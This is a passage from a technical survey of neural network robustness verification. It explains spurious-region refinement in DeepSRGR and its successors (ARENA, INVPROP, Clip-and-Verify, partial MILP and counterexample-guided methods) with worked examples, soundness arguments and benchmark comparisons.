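In *ARENA*, Zhong, Ta and Khoo trace the algorithm on a network with two rivals. DeepPoly gives each margin a lower bound of −0.2. One round of refinement on the first rival's region raises that margin's bound to 0.7, which rules the rival out. DeepSRGR then repeats the process for the second rival, starting from the original intervals. If it could not rule out the second rival, the answer for the image would be "unknown" and the work on the first would have been wasted.

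The LPs are the slow part. An LP that refines a neuron for RefinePoly needs only the layers before that neuron. In DeepSRGR the added constraint concerns the output, so even the LP for a single pixel contains the whole network. On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the 784 pixels and roughly 900 unstable ReLUs need about 3,400 LPs for one region in one round. If all nine rivals remain after step 1 and take five rounds each, an image would need about 150,000 LPs, or somewhat fewer if some ReLUs become stable.

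Newer verifiers use the same idea without an LP solver. In the running example, DeepPoly's own back-substitution already provides the necessary constraint, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0. Under this constraint, x₁ is largest when x₂ takes its smallest value, −1, which gives x₁ ≤ 0. Setting x₁ = −1 likewise gives x₂ ≤ −2/3. The LPs found the same bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula on a GPU as part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2025 verification competition. In a deep network, one such constraint is weaker than the LP's full set, so the bounds can be looser. Kotha and colleagues keep the relaxation of the whole network but work on the dual problem. They attach a non-negative multiplier to the output constraint and improve it by gradient ascent. Every value of the multiplier gives a sound bound, so they can stop at any time.

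### Why repeating the LPs helps here

Without the added output constraint, a second pass of LPs through the network cannot tighten any bounds. Kotha and colleagues point out that the constraint makes the bound on an early neuron depend on the relaxations of all later neurons. Tighter intervals then give tighter triangle relaxations, which allow fewer violating points, so the next LPs find still tighter intervals.

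The ReLUs p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from earlier show the effect over several rounds. Their sum never exceeds 2, but DeepPoly and the LP only prove p + q ≤ 3. Suppose the property is p + q < 2.1, so that the margin is 2.1 − p − q. DeepSRGR adds p + q ≥ 2.1. The triangles allow at most p + q = x₁ + 2, so x₁ must be at least 0.1. Both ReLU inputs are then at least 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 instead of −2, which lowers the upper sides of both triangles. The next round uses the lower sides, and so on:

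| After round | Smallest x₁ in the region | Interval of both ReLU inputs | DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | [−2, 2] | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10 | [−0.90, 2] | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.62 | [−0.38, 2] | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.87 | [−0.13, 2] | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.99 | [−0.01, 2] | 0.09 |

After four rounds the region is empty. DeepSRGR has used only triangles and LPs to prove a bound that no single LP with triangles can reach. This doesn't contradict Salman and colleagues, whose limit applies to bounds that hold for the whole box.

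Each round roughly halves the negative part of the two intervals, and the proof succeeds once that part is about as small as the true margin, so a property with half the margin needs about one more round. The property p + q < 2.02 is also true but takes six rounds, so DeepSRGR would stop before proving it with its default limit of five.

Sometimes more rounds do not help. Suppose the property is p + q < x₁ + 1.5, where the network carries x₁ to the output through a ReLU that is always on. The joint constraint from the previous section gives p + q ≤ x₁ + 1, so the property is true with a margin of at least 0.5. But the triangles allow p + q = x₁ + 2 at every input in the box, so every input seems able to violate the property by the same amount. The added constraint removes no inputs, all the LPs return the old intervals, and the rerun of DeepPoly is identical to the first run. The method makes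 progress only when the apparent violations are concentrated in part of the input box or part of a neuron's range. Here they are spread evenly, so proving the property requires a joint constraint, a binary variable or a split of the input box.

### A region instead of a counterexample

DeepSRGR resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying programs. In that technique, the verifier finds one point that seems to violate the property and checks whether the real program can produce it. If it can't, the verifier refines the abstraction to exclude that point and tries again. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) apply this technique to neural networks in *Abstraction and Refinement*. They verify an abstract version of the network with a complete tool such as Marabou. Whenever the tool reports a counterexample that the original network does not produce, they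 refine the abstract network to exclude it.

In the running example, the LP's false counterexample is x₁ = x₂ = −1 with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.5. Excluding only this point would achieve little, because the relaxation still allows a violation nearby, with y₁ = 1.05 and y₂ = 0.6 at x₁ = −0.9, x₂ = −1. When refinement excludes one point at a time, its speed depends on how many other false points each step happens to remove. DeepSRGR uses the constraints of the whole region, so each round bounds all the false points together, and it needs no particular point to start from. Yang and colleagues add that a concrete counterexample is hard to construct in their setting.

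The drawback is that DeepSRGR never reports that a network is not robust. If the region contains a real counterexample, the algorithm continues until it reaches N and then returns "unknown". Zhong and colleagues' successor to DeepSRGR can find real counterexamples with little extra computation. Every LP solution includes values for the input neurons, so the successor runs that input through the real network and checks the label.

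### Why a "yes" is correct

The trace of an input consists of the values it produces at all the neurons of the real network. Yang and colleagues base the proof on a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first round and after every round. The invariant is that every trace satisfying the region's added constraints also satisfies all the constraints of the current abstraction Y.

Before the first round, Y is the result of running DeepPoly on the whole box. DeepPoly is sound, so Y contains the trace of every input, including those that satisfy the added constraints.

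Now suppose that the invariant holds for Y, and take any trace that satisfies the added constraints. The LPs optimise over a set that contains this trace, so each of its values lies between the LP minimum and maximum for that neuron. In particular, its input lies in the new, smaller box, and its ReLU inputs lie in the new intervals. If such an interval lies on one side of zero, it correctly determines whether the ReLU is on or off for this trace. If the interval crosses zero, DeepPoly's relaxation is valid for every value inside it. The trace therefore satisfies all the constraints of the new Y, so the invariant still holds after the round.

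DeepSRGR rules out a rival only if no point of Y satisfies the added constraints, either because the LP solver found none or because DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is positive. By the invariant, no trace satisfies these constraints either.

We still have to combine the rivals. Suppose DeepSRGR returns "yes" but some input in the box gives one or more rivals a score at least as high as the correct label's. Take the first of these rivals that DeepSRGR processed. Step 1 cannot have ruled it out, because DeepPoly is sound. All the rivals processed before it score lower than the correct label at this input, so the input's trace satisfies every constraint that defined this rival's region. But DeepSRGR showed that no trace satisfies them all, a contradiction.

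The argument depends on correct LP bounds, which floating-point solvers do not guarantee, but it holds even if DeepPoly's result does not improve from one round to the next.

### When a smaller box makes DeepPoly looser

DeepPoly doesn't always give tighter bounds on a smaller box, because a narrower interval can change which lower bound it picks for a ReLU. In the earlier example, shrinking the interval from [−2, 3] to [−2, 1] made DeepPoly switch from y ≥ x to y ≥ 0, which let in the point x = 1, y = 0.

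This can loosen the bounds of a later neuron. Suppose that neuron computes y − x, which is never negative. With the wide interval, DeepPoly substitutes y ≥ x and gets the exact lower bound of 0. With the narrow one, it substitutes y ≥ 0 and gets −x, which can be as low as −1, so the tighter interval gives a worse bound. Yang and colleagues found such cases in their experiments. The triangle does not have this problem, so only the reruns of DeepPoly loosen bounds.

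A smaller abstraction does not always produce a smaller result, so Kleene's fixed-point theorem cannot be used to show that the sequence of abstractions converges. Yang and colleagues instead prove something weaker. Each unstable ReLU has two possible lower bounds, so a network has only finitely many combinations of them. If the rounds went on forever, at least one combination would recur infinitely often. The abstractions from the rounds that share this combination are nested, each inside the one before.

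Nested abstractions of this kind have a limit that is itself a DeepPoly abstraction. The proof works through the neurons one at a time. The coefficients of a neuron's linear bounds stay within fixed limits, so some subsequence of them converges, and the limiting coefficients define the neuron's bounds in the limit. The convergence theorem then has two parts:

- some subsequence of the abstractions shrinks to a limit, and there are only finitely many such limits;
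- if exactly one combination of lower bounds recurs infinitely often, there is exactly one limit.

If several combinations keep recurring, the sequence may jump between several limits and never settle.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit is empty, so refinement may fail to prove a true property. In the example with p + q < x₁ + 1.5, the sequence is constant, so its limit is the whole original region. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of rounds, but in practice the choices seem to settle quickly. Yang and colleagues ran some difficult regions for 50 rounds, and in those that were not eliminated, no ReLU became stable and no lower bound changed after the ninth round.

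### Three optimisations

In the basic algorithm, the LPs use DeepPoly's constraints, which contain only one lower bound per unstable ReLU. DeepSRGR replaces them with all three sides of the triangle, as the earlier verifier Planet did. This tightens the LP intervals and makes the check in step 3 useful from the start. With DeepPoly's constraints, the check could not succeed in the first round for the first rival, because back-substitution already minimises the margin exactly over those constraints.

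In the earlier example, z = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) with x in [−1, 1], DeepPoly's lower bound on z is −1 and the LP's is −0.5. To prove z > −0.75, DeepSRGR adds the constraint z ≤ −0.75. With the triangle relaxation, the solver immediately finds that no point satisfies the constraints. With DeepPoly's bound y ≥ 0 for the first ReLU, the region still contains points for every x from 0.5 to 1, and DeepSRGR needs a round of LPs and a rerun to eliminate them.

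Another optimisation replaces the inequality y_c − y_t ≤ 0 with the equality y_c − y_t = 0. DeepSRGR only has to search for ties between the correct label and a rival, because if any input in the box gets the wrong label, some input in the box produces a tie. The straight line from the original image to the mislabelled input stays inside the box, and the scores change continuously along it. The correct label is ahead of every rival at the start of the line but not at the end, so it must tie with a rival somewhere on the way. At the first tie no other rival is ahead, so one could also add y_c ≥ y_s for every other rival s. Yang and colleagues add this only for the rivals already ruled out.

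The equality makes the region smaller, but if the property is true, it cannot tighten the input neurons' intervals more than the inequality does in the first round. For any input that the inequality leaves in the region, the abstraction contains both a false point with a margin of zero or less and the input's real trace, which has a positive margin. The abstraction's constraints are linear, so every point on the line between these two also satisfies them, and one of those points has a margin of exactly zero. The input therefore stays in the region. Any gain in the first round must come from neurons in deeper layers, and the running example has none.

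Only the 2020 preprint by Yang and colleagues describes this optimisation. The version published in 2021 omits it but reports the same proof counts and runtimes that the preprint gives for runs with the equality, so it is unclear which version of the algorithm produced the published results. According to the preprint, the equality does not work for quantitative robustness, where DeepSRGR estimates what share of the box might be misclassified. For that, the region has to cover all the misclassified inputs, not just the ties.

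DeepSRGR also optimises the order in which it handles the rivals. It starts with the smallest region because small regions are easier to rule out, and each success adds a constraint y_c ≥ y_s to the larger regions that follow. The exact size of a region is hard to compute, so DeepSRGR uses DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin as a guide. The closer this bound is to zero, the smaller the region probably is.

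Zhong and colleagues use the same measure but start with the largest region. One surviving region makes the answer "unknown", so trying the hardest one first saves the time that DeepSRGR would have spent on the others. This order loses some precision, because the hardest region is refined without the constraints that the easier ones would have added.

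## What has spurious-region refinement verified, and how was it extended?

In 2020, Yang and colleagues ran DeepSRGR on the 50-image MNIST benchmark, for which they had picked the images at random and trained the four networks themselves. DeepPoly had failed on at least half of the images for every network. The last column of the table is DeepSRGR's total runtime divided by the number of images it proved beyond those DeepPoly proved.

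| Network | ε | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | Average time | Longest time | Seconds per additional image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s | 3,384 s | 1,900 |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s | 7,508 s | 7,000 |
| 6×200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s | 23,157 s | 28,100 |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s | 61,760 s | 40,700 |

The gain fell from 21 images on the smallest network to 11 on the largest, while the average time rose more than elevenfold. One image on 9×200 took 17 hours. The network names here give the number of hidden layers, so this 9×200 network is not the ERAN network of the same name, and its results can't be compared directly with RefineZono's.

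DeepSRGR ran on a CPU server with up to 96 processes at once. It used Python and CBC, an open-source LP solver, so a better implementation would lower these times, though probably not to seconds. Zhong and colleagues later rewrote DeepSRGR in C and report that it was about as slow as their own tool, ARENA, or slower. ARENA averaged over an hour per image on ERAN's 9×200 network, even with a two-hour limit.

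The sample is small, and the hard radii favour refinement. At an easier radius, DeepPoly alone would prove most images, leaving fewer for refinement to prove.

### Larger radii, and when more rounds help

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each tool could verify on three MNIST images. They also counted how many unstable ReLUs DeepSRGR settled as on or off at its own largest radius. The last column gives the average share settled per spurious region for each image.

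| Network | Largest radius, DeepPoly → DeepSRGR | Unstable ReLUs | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×20 | 0.034 → 0.047; 0.017 → 0.023; 0.017 → 0.023 | 34–51 | 48%, 52%, 74% |
| 3×100 | 0.045 → 0.060; 0.024 → 0.030; 0.035 → 0.046 | 155–199 | 35%, 37%, 43% |
| 9×200 | 0.021 → 0.023; 0.010 → 0.011; 0.017 → 0.019 | 877–987 | 10%, 27%, 24% |
| 6×500 | 0.037 → 0.044; 0.020 → 0.022; 0.033 → 0.040 | 1,213–1,504 | 46%, 33%, 51% |

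The radius grew by at least 35% on the smallest network but by only 10 to 12% on 9×200. It grew by 10 to 21% on 6×500, which has more neurons than 9×200, so depth may matter more than size, although three images are weak evidence.

DeepSRGR eliminated more than half of the spurious regions within two rounds. Yang and colleagues reran the 15 images that it had failed to prove on 3×100, raising the limit from five rounds to 20 and then to 50. DeepSRGR proved two more images with 20 rounds and no others with 50.

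The extra rounds eliminated 13 more regions, nine in rounds 6 to 8 and the others in rounds 13, 22, 27 and 32. Eliminating three regions after round 20 did not prove another image, because an image is proven only when all its regions are eliminated. Thirteen regions survived all 50 rounds, one for each unproven image, as expected from an algorithm that stops at the first region it cannot eliminate.

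DeepSRGR settled an average of 103 ReLUs in the newly eliminated regions, nearly half of them in the last round, compared with between eight and nine in the surviving regions. Each settled ReLU seems to tighten the bounds that settle others, so a region where this process never starts is unlikely to be eliminated. ARENA has a related optional rule that stops work on an image when a round settles no more ReLUs.

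### Bounding the share of misclassified inputs

A network is not robust on a box if it misclassifies even one input in it. Yang and colleagues also verify a weaker property, quantitative robustness. A network is η-robust on a box if it labels at least a share η of the inputs in the box correctly. To prove this, a verifier needs an upper bound on the share that may be misclassified.

DeepSRGR gets such a bound from the regions it fails to eliminate. For each of these regions, the LPs have still shrunk the input box, and the smaller box contains every input on which the rival could win. Dividing its volume by the original box's volume gives an upper bound on the share of such inputs. Adding these ratios over all remaining rivals bounds the total share. If boxes overlap, the sum counts some inputs more than once, which loosens the bound but keeps it sound.

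In the running example, one round of LPs shrinks the input box to a twelfth of its area. If DeepSRGR had stopped there without a proof, it could still have reported that at least 91.6% of the inputs get the correct label. The remaining region is a triangle with half the area of the smaller box. DeepSRGR uses the box because no known method quickly computes the exact volume of a high-dimensional polytope, and a randomised estimate may not be sound.

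Yang and colleagues tested this on three of the ACAS Xu networks, with five random inputs for each. They increased the largest radius that DeepPoly could prove by 0.02 to 0.06, which gives 75 cases. They split each box into 32 equal pieces and analyzed each one. For DeepPoly alone, the bound on the misclassified share is the fraction of pieces it cannot prove. DeepSRGR's bound was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of the cases, and less than a tenth in more than 75%.

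The comparison somewhat favors DeepSRGR. DeepPoly counts an undecided piece in full, so a single failure moves its bound by 1/32, or about 3%, while DeepSRGR counts only the part of the piece that the LPs cannot rule out. Splitting the box into more pieces would make DeepPoly's bound finer, which is practical with only five inputs.

### ARENA: joint constraints and several rivals at once

DeepSRGR's LPs relax each ReLU separately with a triangle, and the rerun with 50 rounds suggests that the looseness of this relaxation is what stops it. ARENA (Zhong et al., 2023) keeps DeepSRGR's loop but adds PRIMA's joint constraints to the LPs. It groups unstable ReLUs in threes, and neighbouring groups share one neuron. With such a joint constraint, the LP solver immediately proves p + q < x₁ + 1.5, a property on which DeepSRGR makes no progress.

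ARENA also eliminates several rivals together. It replaces the "or" between them, which an LP cannot express, with the convex hull of the cases. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, the correct label's score y₁ lies in [0.8, 4.8] and the rivals' scores y₂ and y₃ lie in [0, 2]. The property fails if y₁ ≤ y₂ or y₁ ≤ y₃. The convex hull of these two cases adds just two inequalities to the intervals:

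y₁ ≤ y₂ + y₃ and y₁ ≤ 2.

One round with these constraints raises the lower bounds of both margins from −0.2 to 0.2, which proves the property. The hull loses some precision because it contains points such as y₁ = 2, y₂ = y₃ = 1, where the correct label leads both rivals by 1. Refining the rival y₂ alone had raised the lower bound of its margin to 0.7.

To compute the hull, ARENA uses the double description method, which keeps each polytope both as a list of inequalities and as a list of corners. Adding the negated property to a polytope is easy with inequalities, since it only means appending one more. The hull of several polytopes is easy with corners, since it only means pooling them. ARENA therefore works in four steps:

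1. For each rival in the batch, it writes down the inequalities on the output scores, including bounds on their sums and differences, and adds the constraint that this rival wins.
2. It converts each set of inequalities into corners.
3. It pools the corners of all the rivals.
4. It converts the pooled corners back into inequalities and adds them to the LP.

The conversions take time exponential in the number of dimensions, which is one more than the number of rivals in the batch. A batch of two rivals starts from 26 bounds on sums and differences, and a batch of five from 728. Zhong and colleagues allow at most five rivals per batch.

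ARENA first handles the hardest rival alone, then processes the rest in batches only if the first took at most two rounds. On 6×200, refinement proved 26 images without batches, at 4,810 seconds per proven image, and 23 with batches of five, at 1,297 seconds. Some of this speed-up may arise because the average no longer includes the three lost images, which were probably among the slow ones. On 6×100, both settings proved 22 images, and batching cut the time per image from 1,414 to 1,048 seconds.

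The third change is that ARENA checks whether any LP solution is a real counterexample, so it can report that a network is *not* robust.

### How ARENA compares with its rivals

Zhong and colleagues ran ARENA on the first 100 test images for ten MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from ERAN's collection, with Gurobi as the LP solver. They count an image as settled if the tool either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, and they report that ARENA settled 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR and 16.6% more than PRIMA. These figures are evidently percentage points. Over all ten networks, ARENA settled 582 images, a third more than PRIMA's 438.

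ARENA resolves 144 more images than PRIMA, of which 81 are proved and 63 are refuted by counterexamples. A good part of its gain over DeepSRGR also comes from counterexamples, because DeepSRGR never refutes anything. The table shows the images proved, the images refuted (after the plus sign) and the average time per image for six of the networks. The last column is for the November 2022 version of α,β-CROWN, which ran on a GPU.

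| Network | ARENA | PRIMA | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3×100 | 63 + 5, 88 s | 69, 124 s | 81 + 13, 41 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 45 + 6, 650 s | 38, 173 s | 82 + 8, 182 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 43 + 6, 3,858 s | 29, 239 s | 79 + 9, 456 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 69 + 7, 177 s | 70, 84 s | 83 + 16, 9 s |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 31 + 9, 2,703 s | 20, 270 s | 21 + 20, 600 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed | 31 + 7, 3,417 s | 30, 231 s | 36 + 22, 284 s |

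The comparison with PRIMA on fully connected networks is questionable. Zhong and colleagues ran PRIMA on every network with settings that its developers had published for a convolutional one. These settings encode the last layers as a MILP, which ERAN's documentation advises against for fully connected networks. On what appears to be the same 9×200 network at the same radius, the older kPoly had proved 53% of the images, while ARENA's 43 proofs are at most 49% of the images it ran on. A well-tuned PRIMA would therefore probably have matched or beaten ARENA on that network.

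ARENA proved more images than the August 2022 version of α,β-CROWN on all five networks that Zhong and colleagues tested, including 69 against 39 on ConvSmall. The November version was ahead of ARENA on all but one network, CIFAR-10 6×500. Zhong and colleagues report that ARENA settled 79.3% as many images as α,β-CROWN, but this figure covers seven networks and leaves out four MNIST networks on which α,β-CROWN also used MILPs to tighten bounds. With those included, ARENA settled 71% as many, 665 against 939.

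### Output constraints without an LP solver

Later verifiers kept the output constraint and dropped the LP solver. Kotha and colleagues built one such method, INVPROP, into α,β-CROWN. They set out to find which inputs lead to a given set of outputs (the preimage of that set), a more general problem than robustness. Their toy network shows why a verifier needs both input and output constraints. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for x in [−2, 2], and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input constraint alone gives x ∈ [−2, 2], and the output constraint alone gives only x ≤ 1.02. Together they give x ∈ [0, 0.01].

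INVPROP computes its bounds on a GPU using a modified back-substitution that includes the multipliers for the output constraints described in the previous section. Setting these multipliers to zero gives ordinary back-substitution.

Kotha and colleagues reran DeepSRGR's benchmark of 50 images per network with a limit of five minutes per image. DeepSRGR's results in the table are from 2020.

| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
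|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 35, 781 s | 45, 7.4 s | 45, 6.4 s |
| 6×100 | 31, 1,689 s | 38, 6.7 s | 39, 8.7 s |
| 6×200 | 25, 6,178 s | 29, 5.4 s | 30, 1.0 s |
| 9×200 | 36, 8,960 s | 37, 3.2 s | 40, 1.9 s |

The table gives 25 proofs for DeepSRGR on 6×200, the figure in Yang and colleagues' own paper, although Kotha and colleagues list 31. The GPU times are probably averages over solved images only, because images that reached the five-minute limit would have made them much higher. Even so, the gap in speed is very large. The output constraint explains little of it, since α,β-CROWN was already ahead on every network without INVPROP. Adding the constraint produced five more proofs in 200 images.

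INVPROP helped more on an object-detection network, a modified YOLOv2 with 167,000 neurons. Kotha and colleagues removed the easy cases, leaving 116. α,β-CROWN proved 48 of these on its own and 54 with INVPROP. A violation in this benchmark requires several output conditions to hold at once, so a verifier can add all of them as constraints. Refining every layer with INVPROP takes time quadratic in the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues applied it only to the last two hidden layers.

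The largest gains came from preimages. For a simple control system, Kotha and colleagues bounded the set of states from which the system hits an obstacle up to ten steps later. Their bound had 1.46 times the set's true volume and took 18 seconds to compute. The best earlier method, which solves LPs but doesn't use the output constraint when bounding hidden neurons, gave 4,021 times the true volume in 43 seconds. Any state is allowed as input, so the input constraint is almost useless and nearly all the information has to come from the output constraint.

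### Shrinking only the input box

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) applies the idea to zonotopes, in which the inputs and outputs share noise terms and every unstable ReLU adds a new term for its error. An output constraint therefore also constrains the noise terms. To turn it into a constraint on the inputs, the verifier sets each error term to the value that makes a violation easiest.

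In the running example, the zonotope analysis gives y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the error term. The margin is then 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 2 − 0.5e. For given inputs, it is smallest at e = 1, so it can be zero or less only if x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. DeepSRGR derived the same constraint from DeepPoly's bounds.

The verifier discards the inputs that fail the constraint, analyses the rest again and repeats. If this stops making progress, it splits the box. It also reads off the noise values that give the worst output and tests the corresponding input as a possible counterexample. These steps need only matrix operations, so a GPU can process many boxes at once. Koller and colleagues report that the refinement significantly reduces the number of boxes their verifier examines, and that its results are competitive with the top tools in the field's 2024 competition.

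Clip-and-Verify (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, also shrinks the input box between splits. Its relaxed clipping step is the closed-form update from the previous section. After this update, the verifier recomputes each neuron's interval from its stored linear bounds and the smaller box, without a new back-substitution. On one network, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10.

Complete clipping is tighter because it bounds each neuron under the constraint itself instead of over the box around it. In the running example, the constraint x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3 leaves a triangle of inputs, and the box around it gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2/3. Complete clipping attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the constraint, which bounds x₁ + x₂ from above by

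|1 − β| + |1 − 3β| − 3β.

The smallest value, −1 at β = 1, is the exact maximum over the triangle. The expression is piecewise linear in β, so the verifier only has to check the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this method, complete clipping, with Gurobi, which they stopped after ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy.

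Fewer subproblems do not always mean less time. The table shows α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three competition benchmarks where it splits the input box:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142 million, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

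Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% on lsnc but saved only about a quarter of the time, and on nn4sys it was slower than no clipping. With clipping, the verifier proved one more property on ACAS Xu and no additional ones on the other benchmarks. Clipping made a larger difference on a hard stability proof for a simulated quadrotor. α,β-CROWN did not finish the proof within three days without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

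On image classifiers, α,β-CROWN usually splits ReLUs instead of the input box. Assuming a ReLU is off also gives a linear constraint on the inputs, and Zhou and colleagues clip with these constraints. This raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. These gains come from each branch's assumptions about its ReLUs, so they don't measure the value of adding the negated property.

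## Which ReLUs should get a binary variable?

Partial MILP is a compromise between the fast but loose LP and the exact but slow full MILP. The verifier gives a binary variable to a few unstable ReLUs, which Liao and colleagues call "open", and keeps the triangle relaxation for the rest. The bounds are sound whichever ReLUs are open.

Each bound then requires solving at most 2ᴷ LPs, where K is the number of open ReLUs, regardless of how many other ReLUs the network has. As in RefinePoly, the verifier bounds the neurons layer by layer, so the number of bounding problems grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

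Liao and colleagues measured the trade-off on the third layer of the MNIST network 6×100:

| Open ReLUs | Time | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LP) | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 70.8 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| all 116 (full MILP) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Up to about 20 open ReLUs, the solving time rises slowly because the solver, Gurobi, discards most branches. After 24, it doubles with roughly every two additional ReLUs. With 24 open ReLUs, the solver achieves 79% of the full MILP's improvement over the LP in 2% of the full MILP's time. These figures depend on opening the right ReLUs.

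### Keeping the MILP to a few layers

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) limits both the number of binary variables and the part of the network that each MILP covers. To bound a neuron in layer l, the method encodes only a window of the last s layers before that neuron and represents everything earlier by the intervals already computed. The experiments used s between two and four. Refining more neurons in more rounds makes the bounds converge to the exact ones if the window covers the whole network, but not if it is shorter, because the intervals at its start lose the dependencies between neurons.

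Within each layer, they refine the neurons with the highest scores. In a fully connected layer, a neuron's score is the width of its interval, divided by the number of binary variables it already has, times its weight into the next layer. RefineZono used similar quantities to decide which neurons to re-solve. Liao and colleagues test a narrower version of this rule. It gives binary variables only to ReLUs in the layer just before the neuron being bounded, and scores each one by |w|(u − l), where w is its weight into that neuron.

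Huang and colleagues started from ERAN's intervals and measured, on four images per network, how much they could narrow the range of the correct label's score. The range narrowed by 10 to 57% on two fully connected MNIST networks, but by only 2 to 4% on a CIFAR-10 network with 87,394 neurons, where they had to use a window of two layers. All seven networks contained sigmoid activations, so these results are only indirect evidence about choosing ReLUs.

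DeepMIP, the method in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022), places small MILPs inside DeepPoly's back-substitution. Back-substitution replaces ReLU outputs with linear bounds, and the errors of these bounds add up. DeepPoly uses only the fact that the total error is never negative. DeepMIP uses a solver to minimize the total error and tightens the bound by that minimum.

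The ReLUs p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) show what this can gain. DeepPoly proves p + q ≤ x₁ + 2. Its upper bound on p is too high by 1 − |x₁ + x₂|/2, and its upper bound on q by 1 − |x₁ − x₂|/2. Either error alone can be zero, but their sum is at least 1 because |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is at most 2 in the box. So p + q ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum of p + q.

Minimising the error separately does not improve the bound in the running example, where the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The only unstable ReLU has zero error at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, so the bound stays at −0.5, although the error is 1 at the corner where DeepPoly's bound is lowest. A MILP for the whole margin minimises the linear part and the error together, which raises the bound to 0.5.

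### Starting from a spurious counterexample

A failed proof also contains information about which ReLUs matter. *Using Counterexamples to Improve Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and Akshay, 2023) uses this information to refine DeepPoly through a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A solver looks for a counterexample, a point that satisfies DeepPoly's constraints and the negated property, and the method runs the real network on its input. If the counterexample is spurious, the method marks the ReLUs responsible for it, gives each of them a binary variable and starts again.

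To find the responsible ReLUs, the method fixes the input and the false output and goes through the ReLU layers from first to last. At each layer, it looks for a point that still reaches the false output while as many ReLUs as possible have the values that the real network gives them. This search is a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and as many of the others as it can. If all the ReLUs can have their real values, their relaxation did not cause the false output, and the method moves on to the next layer. Otherwise, it marks those that cannot and stops.

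Afzal (2026), in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, his doctoral thesis, gives an example with p and q in the first layer. The second layer computes s = ReLU(q − p) and t = ReLU(p − 0.5q), and the property is s − t ≤ s + t. DeepPoly cannot prove it. The solver returns a point with these values:

| | x₁ | x₂ | p | q | s | t | s − t | s + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious counterexample | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
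| Real network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The values of p and q are wrong, but correcting them still leaves the false output reachable, so the method marks neither. In the second layer, the false output requires t = −0.1, but the real value is 0, so the method marks t. A binary variable for this one ReLU, out of four unstable ones, is enough for the proof. The example is easy because the property only requires that t is not negative. DeepPoly had dropped t ≥ 0, and an LP with the full triangle would have proved the property without any binary variable.

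The same spurious counterexample never recurs, because the marked ReLUs now have their exact values at that input. Every round marks at least one new ReLU, so the method always terminates, at worst with the full MILP. Afzal contrasts this with refinement rules based on weights or gradients, which can leave a spurious counterexample in place.

The thesis also describes a variant that starts from the last ReLU layer and moves backwards. Its first problems contain only the last few layers, which makes them smaller when the responsible ReLUs are deep in the network.

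Afzal tested both variants on 8,496 robustness problems for 11 fully connected MNIST networks, with one CPU and 2,000 seconds per problem. DeepPoly solved 4,633, DeepSRGR 4,687 and kPoly 4,789. The forward variant solved 5,321 and the backward variant 5,380. These last two totals include counterexamples, which the other three tools never report, so the gain in proofs is smaller than the difference in totals. α,β-CROWN solved about 1,000 more problems than Afzal's tool, but his tool solved 121 problems that neither α,β-CROWN nor the other three complete verifiers in the comparison solved.

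Liao and colleagues object that this approach bounds the same output neuron repeatedly, with more open ReLUs each time, so it cannot run these steps in parallel. They say it scales only to networks with about 500 neurons. Afzal's benchmark includes networks with about 3,000 ReLUs, but the overall totals do not show how many problems his tool solved on those.

A spurious counterexample can also guide branch and bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses one to decide which ReLU to split next. The method takes this point from the linear lower bound that the verifier has already computed, rather than from an LP, because LP solvers usually run on a CPU. In the running example, the point matches the LP's spurious counterexample, but in a deep network the two can differ.

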